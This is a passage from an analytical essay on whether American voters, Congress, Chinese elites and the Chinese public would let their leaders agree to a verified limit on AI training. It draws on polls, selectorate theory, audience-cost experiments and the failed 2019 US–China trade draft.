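Answers to even a direct question about a US–China agreement would depend on its wording. Respondents who hear only that two governments will "make AI safer" have no concession to object to. Pollsters would learn more by describing the same limit on training to everyone and telling randomly chosen groups either that Chinese inspectors would visit American data centres or that the United States would lose part of its lead. They could also ask whether the agreement would change respondents' votes, since a president can survive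 a lot of mild disapproval.

### Congress writes many bills and passes few

Members of Congress have been more active against China than public opinion would suggest. *The Big Picture*, a review of Congress by the consulting firm The Asia Group, counts 188 China-related bills from Republicans and 46 from Democrats in the first half of 2025. Congress held 56 hearings on China that year, 47 per cent more than in 2024. Six of the hearings dealt only with AI, and nearly a quarter concerned technology or cybersecurity.

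Three of these efforts produced major laws in 2025:

- The July budget law will end a customs exemption for foreign parcels worth under $800 in 2027.
- The annual defence act restricts American investment in sectors that may support China's military.
- The same act stops federal agencies and recipients of federal funds from buying biotechnology from listed companies, many of them Chinese.

The GAIN AI Act, the bill most closely related to AI, failed. It would have made American chipmakers fill domestic orders before selling advanced chips to "countries of concern", and written existing export controls into law. The Senate included it in its version of the defence act. The White House, its AI adviser David Sacks, House leaders and Nvidia opposed it, and negotiators dropped it from the final text.

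If the bill had passed, it would have affected diplomacy as well as trade, because a president can offer to relax a control that the executive branch imposed but not one that Congress has fixed in law. By Schelling's reasoning, this could strengthen American negotiators if China was willing to make an AI deal without getting chips. If China insisted on chips, the law would make a deal impossible.

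Many Republican hawks avoided a direct fight with Trump after he allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* reported in September 2025 that Democrats wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to testify about the arrangement, but no Republican joined them. A spokesperson for Senator Jim Banks, who wrote the GAIN AI Act, said that Banks trusted the president's judgement on China. The bill did not directly restrict exports. A supporter outside Congress described it as a way to regain some control over chip sales without opposing the president's H20 policy.

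John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, publicly opposed the H20 sales. But Republicans took no legislative or legal action when Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing the law that required TikTok to be sold or banned, even though Congress had passed it.

Loyalty explains only part of this. With a narrow House majority, the Speaker could lose no more than three Republican votes on most party-line measures. Congress also spent most of 2025 on nominations, the budget and a 43-day government shutdown, so the defence act was almost the only way to pass a bill on China. Some members may also have accepted the argument, made by both Nvidia and administration officials, that America is safer if Chinese companies depend on American chips than if they buy from Huawei.

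### Resistance to the thaw of 2026

Opposition became more visible after Trump allowed exports of the more powerful H200 chip in January 2026. Members of both parties then introduced more than 20 bills to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips or the equipment for making them, according to The Star's *Trump’s China thaw faces resistance from Congress and his own administration*, published in June. Shortly before Trump visited Beijing in May, a bipartisan group in the House also introduced a bill that would effectively ban electric vehicles with Chinese software or hardware, because he had spoken of letting Chinese carmakers into the country.

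Democrats have also attacked the administration as too soft on China, even though their own voters favour cooperation. Senator Elissa Slotkin said it had "repeatedly caved" to China. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, criticised the H200 decision as a strategic error that conceded critical capabilities. Both attacks fit premise 1, since they describe a deal with China as weakness. They also suggest that a Democratic president could not count on Republican restraint, because even the party whose voters are friendlier to China finds the accusation useful.

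Other members of Congress want calmer relations. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, led a bipartisan delegation to China in September 2025 and said afterwards that the two countries had to learn to coexist. The Republican senator Steve Daines has supported Trump's commercial diplomacy. Jessica Chen Weiss, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, told the South China Morning Post that the old consensus on China had broken down. David Meale, a former American diplomat in Beijing, thought the consensus was still "deeply institutionalised" in Washington and would prevent much of Trump's friendliness from becoming policy.

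Officials' conduct gives Meale some support. After Trump spoke of using arms sales to Taiwan as leverage, his administration stressed that its policy had not changed. Within weeks of the Beijing summit, the trade office proposed new tariffs on China and dozens of other countries. The tariffs are ambiguous evidence of resistance, because Trump likes tariffs and may have wanted these himself. The hawks in government had also been losing influence. Bloomberg Law's *China Hawks Grow Queasy Over Trump’s Push for Deals With Beijing* (2025) reported that they feared being sidelined as technology companies gained access to the president.

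Officials could do more to obstruct a limit on AI training than they could to obstruct a joint statement, which a president can approve quickly. A limit requires years of work by officials who draft the rules, visit data centres and decide whether a suspicious Chinese facility is a violation. If they think the agreement is a mistake, they can interpret every ambiguity against it. These officials do not face elections, and one-party states have them too, so this obstacle does not by itself make an agreement harder for a democracy than for an autocracy.

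### Companies and think tanks

The technology industry is not a single dovish audience. Nvidia helped to defeat the GAIN AI Act and often sides with those who want better relations with China, but a strict limit on AI training would probably reduce demand for its chips in both the US and China. It could therefore support a president's trade deal but oppose an AI agreement. AI developers might divide differently, since some American companies have said they favour slowing down.

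Think tanks disagree about whether the public supports the China hawks. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favours a more restrained foreign policy, calls the hawks a self-sustaining industry that has lost touch with public sentiment, a view that suits its cause. American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants to separate the American and Chinese economies, reports a similar finding, which is more persuasive because it goes against the think tank's own position. In its survey, even respondents it classed as China hawks preferred closer economic cooperation to further separation by 55 to 24 per cent. But most Americans in the survey were sceptical about sharing technology, the area where the Chicago Council also found the strongest support for restrictions.

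Foreign policy specialists may matter more than either organisation, because presidents recruit from among them. *US Foreign Policy Leaders Say America Should Take an Active Role* (Busby, Tama and Monten, 2026) reports a survey of 449 people in government, think tanks, the media and universities. More than 90 per cent wanted the United States to take an active part in world affairs, but they split along party lines over tariffs and the war with Iran. A president's advisers may likewise bring their party's quarrels over China into the White House.

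### The November 2026 midterms

If presidents avoid making deals with China because they fear voters, China should matter in elections. Before the 2026 campaign, The Asia Group predicted that China would be visible in the midterms but only a "tertiary" influence on opinion, and that it would come up mainly through local concerns such as soybean sales and factory jobs.

Voters' priorities were consistent with that forecast. Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues (2026), in *Americans, Foreign Policy, and the 2026 Midterms*, report that in July 37 per cent named inflation and the cost of living as most important to their vote, 19 per cent named government corruption and 19 per cent named control of Congress. That leaves about a quarter of voters for all other issues combined, including China and AI.

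However, asking people to name the most important issue can understate the influence of foreign policy. Only 2 per cent named the war with Iran, yet Busby and colleagues note that after the election Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for the result, because it had raised fuel prices and inflation. A politician's explanation is no substitute for a study of how people voted, but it describes a plausible way for foreign policy to affect votes. China policy could affect them in the same way, since 76 per cent of Americans thought tariffs on Chinese goods had been bad for the cost of living.

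By that route, a trade deal would gain a president more support than it lost. The effect of an AI limit on household budgets is less obvious, but a limit could become an economic issue if a slowdown hurt share prices or construction jobs. Voters might then punish a president for the losses, whether or not China had also made concessions.

Surveys of priorities also cannot measure the political penalty for an agreement nobody has signed. No president had accepted a verified limit on AI by November 2026, so candidates had no such concession to attack. The midterms provide some evidence that China was not voters' main concern, but hardly any about what would happen if a president gave China a say over American data centres.

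### Do voters create the constraint?

Cooperating with China can lose a president votes even when most voters favour it, because a small group that cares intensely can outweigh a larger one that does not. In the July 2026 survey, 57 per cent favoured cooperation and 40 per cent favoured limiting China. Suppose, using invented rates, that an agreement won over 2 per cent of the first group and drove away 5 per cent of the second. For every 100 voters, the president would gain about 1.1 votes and lose 2. To avoid a net loss, the president would need supporters to be at least 70 per cent as likely as opponents to change their vote over the issue.

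Hawkish voters are a bigger problem for a Republican who fears a primary election, because they are a majority of MAGA supporters, even before accounting for how strongly they hold their views. This is the strongest argument that elections constrain politicians in 2026, and it holds even if most Americans are not hawkish.

Some of the evidence fits poorly with the idea that legislators are simply following voters on China. Most of the Republican senators who led on China policy and were up for re-election in 2026 held relatively safe seats, though John Cornyn of Texas faced a competitive primary. Congressional activity also increased in 2025 while the public was becoming friendlier to China. If legislators were following voters, they were doing so with a delay or following only some of them.

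Another possibility is that politicians misjudge what voters want. The Asia Group wrote that members of both parties saw electoral benefits in hawkish proposals, and it expected candidates in competitive districts to compete to seem tough on Beijing. That looks like a misreading, given the 57 per cent majority for cooperation. But legislators who restrict chip sales are close to majority opinion, and Friedman's work on issue-image tradeoffs suggests that a candidate may gain from sounding tougher than voters want policy to be. Politicians' conduct is also only indirect evidence of what they think voters want. A direct test would be to ask legislators to estimate their constituents' answers to the Chicago Council's question and compare the estimates with the actual answers.

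If politicians do overestimate how hawkish voters are, the mistake constrains presidents as much as real hostility would. But it would be easier to correct, since it might take only one president signing an agreement and suffering no political damage.

### Do voters follow their party's leaders?

A president would have less to fear if voters took their views from party leaders. In a recent example, the share of Republicans who viewed Canada favourably fell from 85 to 62 per cent in the year to February 2026, amid Trump's trade disputes with the country and his talk of making it a US state, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gallup observes that Republicans tend to support the direction of the United States when a Republican is president.

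Opinion on China has followed Trump less closely. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Republicans with a favourable view of China fell from 23 to 18 per cent in Gallup's polls and rose only from 16 to 18 per cent in Pew's. Both polls came before the Beijing summit in May, but most MAGA supporters still wanted to limit China's power in the Chicago Council's survey that July. However, 63 per cent of all Republicans had wanted the same a year earlier, and MAGA supporters were probably more hawkish than the rest of the party then too, so some of them may have moved towards Trump's position.

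Democrats' support for cooperation with China rose by 19 points between 2024 and 2025, when Trump was raising tariffs on the country. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs suggests that distrust of his version of competition was one reason. Reaction against Trump does not seem to be the only cause, because Democrats did not turn against cooperation when he later became friendlier towards Xi. In July 2026, 72 per cent of liberal Democrats and 64 per cent of moderate and conservative ones still favoured it. Higher prices, or greater worry about problems at home, may explain more of the change.

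Trust in a leader can affect whether voters accept a deal with China, even if their opinion of China stays the same. In March 2026, 71 per cent of Republicans were confident that Trump would make good decisions about China, as were 78 per cent of Republicans aged 50 and over, the group most likely to call China an enemy. These voters may dislike China and still accept that a deal is sound because Trump made it. Hawkish leaders are supposed to have this advantage. Only 11 per cent of Democrats were confident in him, so some voters who want cooperation with China might reject it on Trump's terms.

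Older Republicans would probably not trust a Democratic president as they do Trump, and Republicans in Congress would have no partisan reason to stay quiet. Trump also does not have to face re-election. His freedom to deal with Xi in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how much freedom a first-term Democrat would have, particularly to agree to a limit that required new laws or the Senate's approval.

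### The hawks' reply

Many hawks would deny that they are afraid of voters. Moolenaar objected to chip sales on the grounds that China's military could use the technology against American troops. Supporters of the investment restrictions likewise argued that American money should not pay for Chinese military modernisation or surveillance. If these claims are right, a senator should resist a bad deal regardless of the polls, and attributing that resistance to electoral pressure avoids the question of whether it is justified.

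The safe seats support this reply. Senators with little to fear from an election have less reason to fake a position, and some of them opposed a president whom their voters trust. The hawks can also point out that public opinion has responded to China's conduct. Gallup recorded its highest favourable rating of China, 72 per cent, in early 1989. After the government crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square that June, the rating fell to 34 per cent.

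China's conduct cannot fully explain how hawkish American politicians are, though. Republicans who thought chip sales were dangerous were much less willing than Democrats to confront Trump over them, even though having a Republican in the White House did not make China's military less threatening. These Republicans' concern about China may be sincere, but party loyalty affects how far they act on it.

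Anyone negotiating an AI limit needs to know why senators are hawkish. Senators who fear a primary challenge need political cover, which a president their voters trust can provide. Those who fear Chinese cheating need inspections, and might support an intrusive agreement even if the chip industry objected. Their fear of cheating does not depend on elections, and Chinese officials could have the same fear about the United States.

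## What a one-party leadership is free to concede

An American senator who votes to limit AI can lose a primary election over it. No member of the Chinese leadership faces that risk, and premise 3 depends on this difference. But even without elections, colleagues can conspire against a leader who makes a concession, and citizens can protest.

### A small group to satisfy

Autocrats need the support of fewer people than elected leaders do. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues made this the basis of selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in office. An American president's winning coalition is tens of millions of voters, while Xi's may be a few dozen senior officials and generals.

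The number of supporters a leader needs matters because a small group can be compensated directly. Suppose an AI agreement costs each supporter $1,000. A leader who needs 20 people can make up their losses for $20,000, through promotions or bigger budgets. A president who needs 70 million voters would need $70 billion, so it is usually better to choose a policy those voters like.

Members of a small coalition also risk more by changing sides, because a new leader may not need them. Let v be the value of a place in the winning coalition and c the cost of the agreement to one member. If that member helps a rival take power and cancel the agreement, the chance of keeping a place is roughly W/S, where W is the size of the coalition and S the size of the selectorate. In this simplified version of the theory, the member stays loyal as long as:

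c ≤ v × (1 − W/S)

If a place in the leader's coalition is worth 10 and the leader needs the support of 20 people out of 200, members will tolerate an agreement that leaves them up to 9 worse off. If the leader needs 100 of the 200, they will tolerate a loss of only 5.

The calculation treats all members alike, but an agreement would hurt some far more than others. A general whose weapons programme it would end might lose more than any promotion could make up for. The theory also explains only why an autocrat can survive an unpopular concession, not whether the autocrat will want to make one. Goldfien expects that hawkish autocrats seldom will.

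### Control over the news

Chinese leaders can also influence what people hear about a deal. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* reports that press freedom and the rules for appointing or removing leaders affect audience costs, beyond the effect of regime type. China has no free press, and in 2018 it abolished the two-term limit on its presidency.

Propaganda can reduce criticism of a policy, but only to a limited extent. In *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, Fisman, Li and Miao (2025) showed people in China short videos about a proposed public security law. Nationalist videos in favour of the law cut the share of people willing to send the government critical feedback by 4.8 percentage points, from about 11 per cent. Videos that criticised the law raised the share by 6.6 points. Criticism had at least as much effect as praise, so a government that wants public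 support has a reason to censor as well as to persuade.

The end of China's zero-Covid policy shows how a leadership can present a retreat as a success. Xi had defended strict lockdowns for almost three years before the government abandoned them in December 2022. Two months later the party's top leaders declared a decisive victory over the epidemic. Voters had no election in which to reject that account. But street protests had broken out just before the change, which suggests that Chinese citizens can put pressure on their leaders.

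Other concessions attract little attention. The political scientist Taylor Fravel counted 23 Chinese territorial disputes since 1949 and found that China offered concessions in 17, usually ending up with less than half of the disputed land. Nearly all these compromises concerned remote land borders, and none concerned Taiwan. Most people know little about remote borders or ceilings on training runs, so Chinese leaders could probably accept a ceiling without much public reaction. That would change if citizens came to see AI, like Taiwan, as a matter of national standing.

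### Autocrats who answer to their colleagues

The political scientist Jessica Weeks, who later ran the Arctic experiments with Mattes, argued in 2008 that most autocrats are more vulnerable than this account implies. In her view, a leader can face audience costs without elections if three conditions hold:

- People who could remove the leader are able and willing to act together.
- They think worse of a leader who makes a threat and backs down than of one who never made it.
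- Foreign governments can see that the leader is at risk.

Acting together is difficult because an official who opposes the leader alone may end up in prison. Each official needs to know what the others will do, but asking them is dangerous if the leader controls the secret police. Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 only after securing the cooperation of the KGB, the security service, which he did not personally control. Nearly all the top officials kept their posts afterwards. In selectorate theory's terms, their chance of keeping a place was close to 1, so they had little reason to tolerate a leader whose policies they disliked.

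Saddam Hussein's officials in Iraq were in the opposite position. Saddam used the intelligence services to find dissenters and filled top posts with relatives and loyal associates, who would probably have lost power with him. Weeks calls regimes like this personalist and expects their leaders to face hardly any audience costs.

She tested the argument on military disputes between 1946 and 1999 by examining how often the target of a threat responded with military action. If foreign governments believe a leader would suffer at home for backing down, they should resist that leader's threats less often. The table gives her estimates, which allow for differences in military power, geography and the issue in dispute.

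| Regime that made the threat | Estimated chance of military resistance |
|---|---|
| Established democracy | About 27% |
| Single-party state | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

Targets of threats resisted single-party states no more often than they resisted established democracies. Weeks studied threats of force, so this is indirect evidence about concessions. A target might also resist a personal dictator for other reasons, such as believing that the dictator has little to gain from a war. Still, colleagues who can punish a leader for bluffing can presumably also punish one for signing a bad agreement. If Weeks is right, premise 3 is too broad as a claim about one-party states, though it could still be true of China under Xi.

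### Personal rule under Xi

Weeks took her categories from the political scientist Barbara Geddes. Two of Geddes's criteria for personalist rule are that the leader personally controls the security apparatus and that high office depends on the leader's favour. China has moved towards personalist rule on both criteria.

In the decades before Xi, the members of the Politburo Standing Committee shared power to a considerable extent. Hu Jintao handed the party leadership to Xi in 2012 after two terms. Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022, with a Standing Committee made up mostly of his associates and no obvious successor among them.

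Xi has also removed people he promoted. Qin Gang lost his post as foreign minister in 2023 after seven months, and Li Shangfu lost his as defence minister later that year. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, had six officers besides Xi when its term began in 2022. By the end of January 2026, five of the six had lost their posts or come under investigation, including Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general.

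Officials in this position can hardly discuss a leader's mistakes with one another, let alone organise against him. Xi therefore probably has more freedom to make an unpopular concession than Hu had. But the purges do not prove that he feels secure. A leader who keeps finding disloyalty or corruption among his own appointees may hesitate to accept an AI limit that weakens the armed forces, because it could give the remaining generals a shared grievance.

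Personal rule could also make an agreement harder to negotiate and to keep. Generals who fear Xi may not tell him that a military laboratory is breaking the agreement. And if American negotiators think nobody can restrain him, they will not believe Chinese diplomats who say the army would never accept a particular term, even when that is true.

### How Chinese citizens judge a retreat

Weiss compared five surveys and found that Chinese attitudes to foreign policy were more hawkish than dovish. Younger people may be more hawkish than their elders, and internet users and elites were more hawkish still.

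*Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (Li and Chen, 2018) repeated Tomz's American experiment with 3,261 Chinese adults to see whether such a public would punish a bluff. The table shows how much higher disapproval was when the government backed down than when it stayed out of the conflict from the start.

| What the government did before backing down | China | United States |
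|---|---|---|
| Made a verbal threat | 12 points | 16 points |
| Displayed force | 7.5 points | 16 points |
| Used force without casualties | 6.8 points | 23 points |
| Used force and suffered casualties | 13 points | 32 points |

Chinese respondents objected to empty threats, but much less than Americans did once the government had used force. Li and Chen infer that Chinese leaders may have more room for manoeuvre than democratic ones. The estimates are uncertain, though. Empty verbal threats raised disapproval by 5.6 points in the first round of the survey, which was not statistically significant, and by 14 points in the second. The respondents were also younger, better educated and more urban than the Chinese population, and the scenario resembled American interventions more than China's usual actions.

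Backing down raised disapproval by 6.3 points among Communist Party members and by 11 among other respondents. Li and Chen think this casts some doubt on the idea that regime insiders hold leaders to account. The comparison is a weak test of that idea, because the party has about 100 million members and hardly any of them could help remove Xi.

Li and Chen also ran an experiment on a broken promise to cooperate, which is closer to an AI agreement. They asked 2,114 people about a United Nations peacekeeping mission. Compared with when China stayed out, disapproval was 7.3 points higher when it promised to take part and then did not, and 10 points higher when it sent troops and then withdrew them. Of the disapproving respondents who gave a usable reason, 62 per cent mentioned China's international reputation. A Chinese leader might therefore face some public criticism for abandoning an AI agreement,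 as they might for signing one.

Chinese citizens who disapprove cannot vote their leaders out, however. When Li and Chen asked respondents who disapproved what they would do, 52 per cent said they would forward relevant posts online, 23 per cent would write comments of their own and 24 per cent would do nothing. The government monitors such posts, partly because online anger can turn into protest, so leaders may still respond to the criticism.

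### Tough talk and acceptable excuses

A leader with a hawkish public might try to satisfy it with words. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) ran two experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes, one using an invented crisis and the other reminding respondents of selected recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of bluster, or vague threats the government did not carry out. Approval also rose when the government justified restraint by pointing to future success, or stressed past injustices by foreign powers against China.

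Chinese officials could therefore denounce American technology controls in general terms and still sign a limit on AI soon afterwards. They would have more trouble if they had publicly promised a specific act of retaliation and then dropped it. A Chinese leader could also describe a temporary limit as time to prepare for later success. That might satisfy Chinese citizens, but it would alarm American senators who already suspected that China planned to cheat.

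The reason a government gives for backing down matters as well. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested five reasons in a Chinese survey experiment about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Approval of the leader rose above the baseline for making concessions when the government did any of the following:

- Promised economic sanctions instead of force.
- Described China as a peaceful country.
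- Pointed to the cost of conflict for China's development.
- Accepted mediation by the United Nations.

When the leader backed down under American military threats, approval fell below the baseline, especially among nationalists and hawks. An American threat can therefore reduce a Chinese leader's freedom to concede. Tighter chip controls are not a military threat, but Chinese citizens might react similarly if Washington boasted that the controls had forced Beijing to accept an AI limit. The same limit could be easier to defend in China as a United Nations proposal, or as a way to protect economic development from AI accidents.

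Quek and Samuel Chan also found that persuasion techniques used by the Chinese government made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though they did not always change how citizens felt about that rival, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page. The techniques worked less well on highly patriotic people, unless those people knew the government was trying to persuade them.

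An experiment by Quek and John Koo during the US–China trade war found that the Chinese government could reduce public disapproval of de-escalation by describing it as a win. But the United States could undermine that description by claiming the win for itself in the same terms, even if it was the side backing down. An AI agreement could easily run into this problem, because a president who has to convince American voters that China made the larger sacrifice will want to publicise what Chinese leaders want to play down. Beijing can censor some reports of a presidential speech about China, but the speech is hard to hide completely.

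Recent opinion on trade fits these findings. *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (The Star, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,506 mainland adults conducted between late October 2025 and early January 2026. The researchers concluded that the public is "ready to deal but not back down". Respondents wanted the United States to treat China as an equal. An AI limit that set the same ceiling for both countries would formally meet that wish, but it would preserve whatever lead American companies already had.

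### Why a government allows protests

Chinese leaders can sometimes use public anger to show that they have limited freedom to compromise, as Weiss (2013) explains in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*. Protests against a foreign country can turn against the government, and suppressing them also hurts it. The government therefore takes a real risk when it allows them, which makes its refusal to compromise more believable. If it stops them instead, it shows that it wants to keep a compromise possible.

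Suppose a settlement is worth 4 points to the Chinese government, which has to end a street protest before it can sign. Stopping the protest on the first day subtracts 1 point, so the government gains 3 by settling. Stopping it after a week subtracts 6, so the government would lose 2 by settling and prefers to hold out.

In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the Chinese government allowed large protests outside American diplomatic buildings. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the government prevented protests, and the two countries settled the dispute within weeks.

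Public anger may strengthen a government's threats even without street protests. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, reconstructs the 2012 crisis in which China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef also claimed by the Philippines. Online nationalism drew foreign attention to China's threats and helped to deter Philippine resistance. The government also visibly managed the anger, which reassured the other side that the threats depended on what the Philippines did.

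Public opinion can favour restraint as well as confrontation. *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on Chinese opinion, found that popular nationalism during the 2012 dispute with Japan over the Diaoyu Islands reduced Chinese imports and investment from Japan. It also warns against exaggerating the state's influence over opinion. Citizens judge a conflict for themselves, and their support for hawkish policies can fall far enough to give leaders a reason to back down.

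A ceiling on computing power is unlikely to anger the Chinese public as much as a bombed embassy or a disputed island does. Chinese leaders therefore have little to fear from protest if they accept a technical limit on AI. They also cannot easily use public anger to convince American negotiators that China is unable to concede.

### Ministries, security services and the army

Officials can slow an AI deal even when the public is indifferent to it. At least four parts of the Chinese state have a strong interest in the outcome:

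- The foreign ministry conducts much of the diplomacy and benefits when China appears responsible abroad, but it does not run data centres or weapons programmes.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content and public AI services, is concerned above all with control of information.
- The security services protect state secrets and would see foreign inspectors as possible spies.
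- The People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, wants AI for military use and would have to give up capabilities if a limit covered military systems.

The ministries responsible for industry, science and economic planning would want to protect China's effort to catch up with the United States. The foreign ministry cannot overrule them because, under Chinese administrative practice, bodies of equal rank cannot give one another binding orders. Nor can it overrule the army, which answers to the Central Military Commission rather than to the civilian government. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, who studied Chinese energy policy in the 1980s, described how projects advanced only after long bargaining between such bodies. Scholars call this system fragmented authoritarianism.

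Suppose five bodies must approve every draft of an AI agreement, and each has an 80 per cent chance of accepting it. If they decide independently, all five will accept a draft only about 33 per cent of the time. If each takes three weeks and they work one after another, every new draft takes about three and a half months to review.

Poor coordination has already caused trouble in military matters. After China's armed forces destroyed a satellite with a missile in January 2007, the foreign ministry took 12 days to confirm it, and foreign observers suspected that its diplomats had not known about the test. After a Chinese fighter jet and an American surveillance plane collided in 2001, Chinese officials did not answer the American ambassador's calls for hours. An AI incident channel could fail in the same way if the official who receives a warning has to wait for the army or the party leadership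 before replying.

Xi can settle disputes between ministries, and he chairs party commissions on cyberspace and foreign affairs that rank above them. But his time is limited, and officials who have watched colleagues disappear in purges may wait for his instructions rather than risk a decision. A senior negotiator with direct access to him could speed up decisions. That would be one reason for Xi to send someone of Cai Qi's rank to AI talks, as rumours suggested he might.

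American agencies disagree as well, but their disagreements are easier to see. Before the Bonn summit, Carter could send Senator Byrd to explain Congress to the German chancellor. Xi would be unlikely to send a general to Washington to explain why the army objects to an AI limit.

### Concessions inside and outside the leadership's reach

Because Xi doesn't answer to voters, he is freer than an American president to accept a limit that would hurt companies and investors without exposing military secrets. Chinese AI companies can lobby officials, but they cannot finance an opposition candidate or take their case to voters. If Xi decided that a ceiling on commercial training runs was in China's interest, he could probably impose it, and state media could describe it as a Chinese contribution to global safety. His freedom from voters makes little difference to joint statements, technical exchanges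 and incident channels, because an American president can accept those too.

China's leader is much less free to make a concession that looks like submission. Quek and Johnston's evidence suggests that a limit accepted under an open American threat would be unpopular in China. An agreement that formally ranked China second in AI would also be hard to defend, because it would contradict China's demand for equal treatment. Chinese negotiators might prefer identical ceilings on computing to an agreement that gave China more computing but openly recognised American leadership.

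Not having to face voters probably isn't enough to make China's leaders accept foreign inspection of secret sites. The main objections would come from the army and the security services, which would have to open their facilities, and perhaps from Xi, who depends on both to stay in power. He could order them to comply, but the absence of elections gives him no reason to. An American president who could ignore voters would face the same objections from the Pentagon.

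China has accepted international inspectors at declared chemical plants since it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The convention also allows inspections of undeclared sites at another member's request, but no government has requested one. China could open commercial data centres to inspectors on similar terms, especially if the inspectors worked for an international body rather than the American government. American hawks, however, worry most about hidden military facilities, so an agreement that covered only declared commercial sites might be acceptable to China's generals but still fail in the Senate.

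## When elites and citizens in a one-party state lose faith in the rival

China's generals and security services would dislike foreign inspectors even if relations with Washington were good. Other officials might dislike the inspectors too if they came to believe the United States uses agreements to hold China back. Premise 5 is that such distrust takes away much of the freedom an autocrat gains from not facing voters.

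### How distrust limits an autocrat

Lost faith in a rival can stop an agreement in three ways:

- Regime elites may obstruct or remove a leader who seems to have trusted the rival too much.
- The leader may conclude that the rival will cheat or leave, so that the freedom to sign is worth little.
- After years of hostile propaganda, the leader may find a sudden reversal hard to explain.

Suppose an AI agreement would gain China 10 points if the United States kept it and lose China 6 if the United States broke it. If Xi thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Washington will keep it, signing gains 3.6 points on average. If he counts losing office as a loss of 100 points, an extra 4 per cent risk of removal would make him refuse. If he is secure in office but having to explain the reversal to the public reduces his gain by 2 points, he still signs. But if he thinks the chance that Washington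 will keep the agreement is only 30 per cent, signing loses 1.2 points on average, and he refuses although nobody is restraining him.

A leader's own doubts therefore reduce his willingness to sign rather than his freedom to do so, but premise 5 treats the two as the same. American negotiators would need to know which problem they faced, because a larger army budget might win over Chinese generals but would not reassure a leader who expects the next U.S. president to abandon the deal.

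### The 2019 trade draft

By the spring of 2019, a year into their trade war, the United States and China had a draft agreement of nearly 150 pages. Vice-Premier Liu He, a close aide to Xi, had negotiated it with the US trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, and the treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin. Late on Friday 3 May, Beijing sent back a heavily edited text. *China backtracked on nearly all aspects of U.S. trade deal* (Lawder, Mason and Martina, 2019) cites six American government and private-sector sources who said that all seven chapters had lost China's commitments to change its laws on matters such as intellectual property theft and forced technology transfer. Two days later President Trump announced that tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods would rise from 10 to 25 per cent.

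The two sides disagree about what the edits meant. A Chinese official told Lawder and colleagues that China was not backtracking, and that changing a law requires procedures nobody can rush. Liu had offered to meet the commitments through regulations instead, but Lighthizer and Mnuchin refused. In a June 2019 white paper, *China's Position on the China-US Economic and Trade Consultations*, China's State Council Information Office called such changes common practice during talks. Claire Reade, a veteran American trade official, told the South China Morning Post that it was not normal to strike out text that had been in place for months.

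The most detailed account of Beijing's reasons comes from Lingling Wei, who covered the talks for the *Wall Street Journal*. In *CLM Insights Interview with Bob Davis and Lingling Wei* (China Leadership Monitor, 2020), she said that Xi had taken the draft to the Politburo Standing Committee in April and that three members, all close allies of his, had rejected it. They thought it favoured the United States, and they objected in particular to changing specific laws by fixed dates under threat of tariffs. Wei added that signing would have made Xi look weak and given his enemies a way to attack him.

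If Wei is right, this is a strong example of regime elites stopping a deal that the leader's own negotiator had made. But she also said Xi himself had doubts, because the Chinese economy was recovering and he thought he would gain by waiting. Allies may oppose a draft because they sense the leader wants them to, and a leader who has changed his mind may find it useful to blame a committee.

Other accounts differ over who made the decision. *How China's top-down political system holds it back* (Chandler and Barrett, 2019) summarises a *New York Times* analysis which argued that only Xi had the authority to order such large changes so late. The analysis said he feared that party rivals would accuse him of humiliating China, and suggested that he may not have seen a translated draft until the final stages. Wei, however, said that Liu kept Xi informed throughout.

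*How Xi Jinping's colleagues rejected an 'unequal' trade deal* (Nakazawa, 2019) argues that the party leadership had constrained Xi, but part of its evidence is that he looked gloomy at public events. *Was this the moment US-China trade talks fell apart?* (Zhou and Wu) reports from a single source that Xi consulted the other 24 Politburo members on 13 May, and that they overwhelmingly thought the Americans had gone too far. That meeting was ten days after the edits, so it can explain China's response to the new tariffs but not the edits.

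It is also uncertain how much distrust of the United States influenced the decision. According to Nakazawa, some people in the party called the draft an "unequal treaty", the term for agreements that foreign powers imposed on imperial China. Rudd's *Trump Hands China an Easy Win in the Trade War* points out that Trump's announcement came almost exactly a century after the May Fourth protests of 1919, which began after President Wilson let Japan take over German possessions in China. But many of the draft's critics worked for state-owned companies that would have lost subsidies, so they had a good reason to talk about national humiliation.

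The Chinese leadership had grounds to doubt that concessions would bring lasting relief from tariffs. On 19 May 2018 the two governments announced that they would refrain from a trade war, but ten days later the United States revived its tariff plan. Lighthizer also wanted to keep tariffs in place after a deal. China's State Council Information Office emphasized the 2018 reversal, though it would have done so whether or not the episode influenced Xi.

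Hostile propaganda seems to have mattered least. *What Derailed the U.S.-China Trade Talks?* (Dotson, 2019) describes a series of editorials in the party newspaper *People's Daily*, published under a pseudonym reserved for authoritative statements. One promised that China would "never yield" to extreme American pressure, but it also called cooperation the only right choice. The editorials left room for a deal because they ruled out compromise only on unspecified "matters of principle". The two governments signed a partial deal eight months after the talks collapsed.

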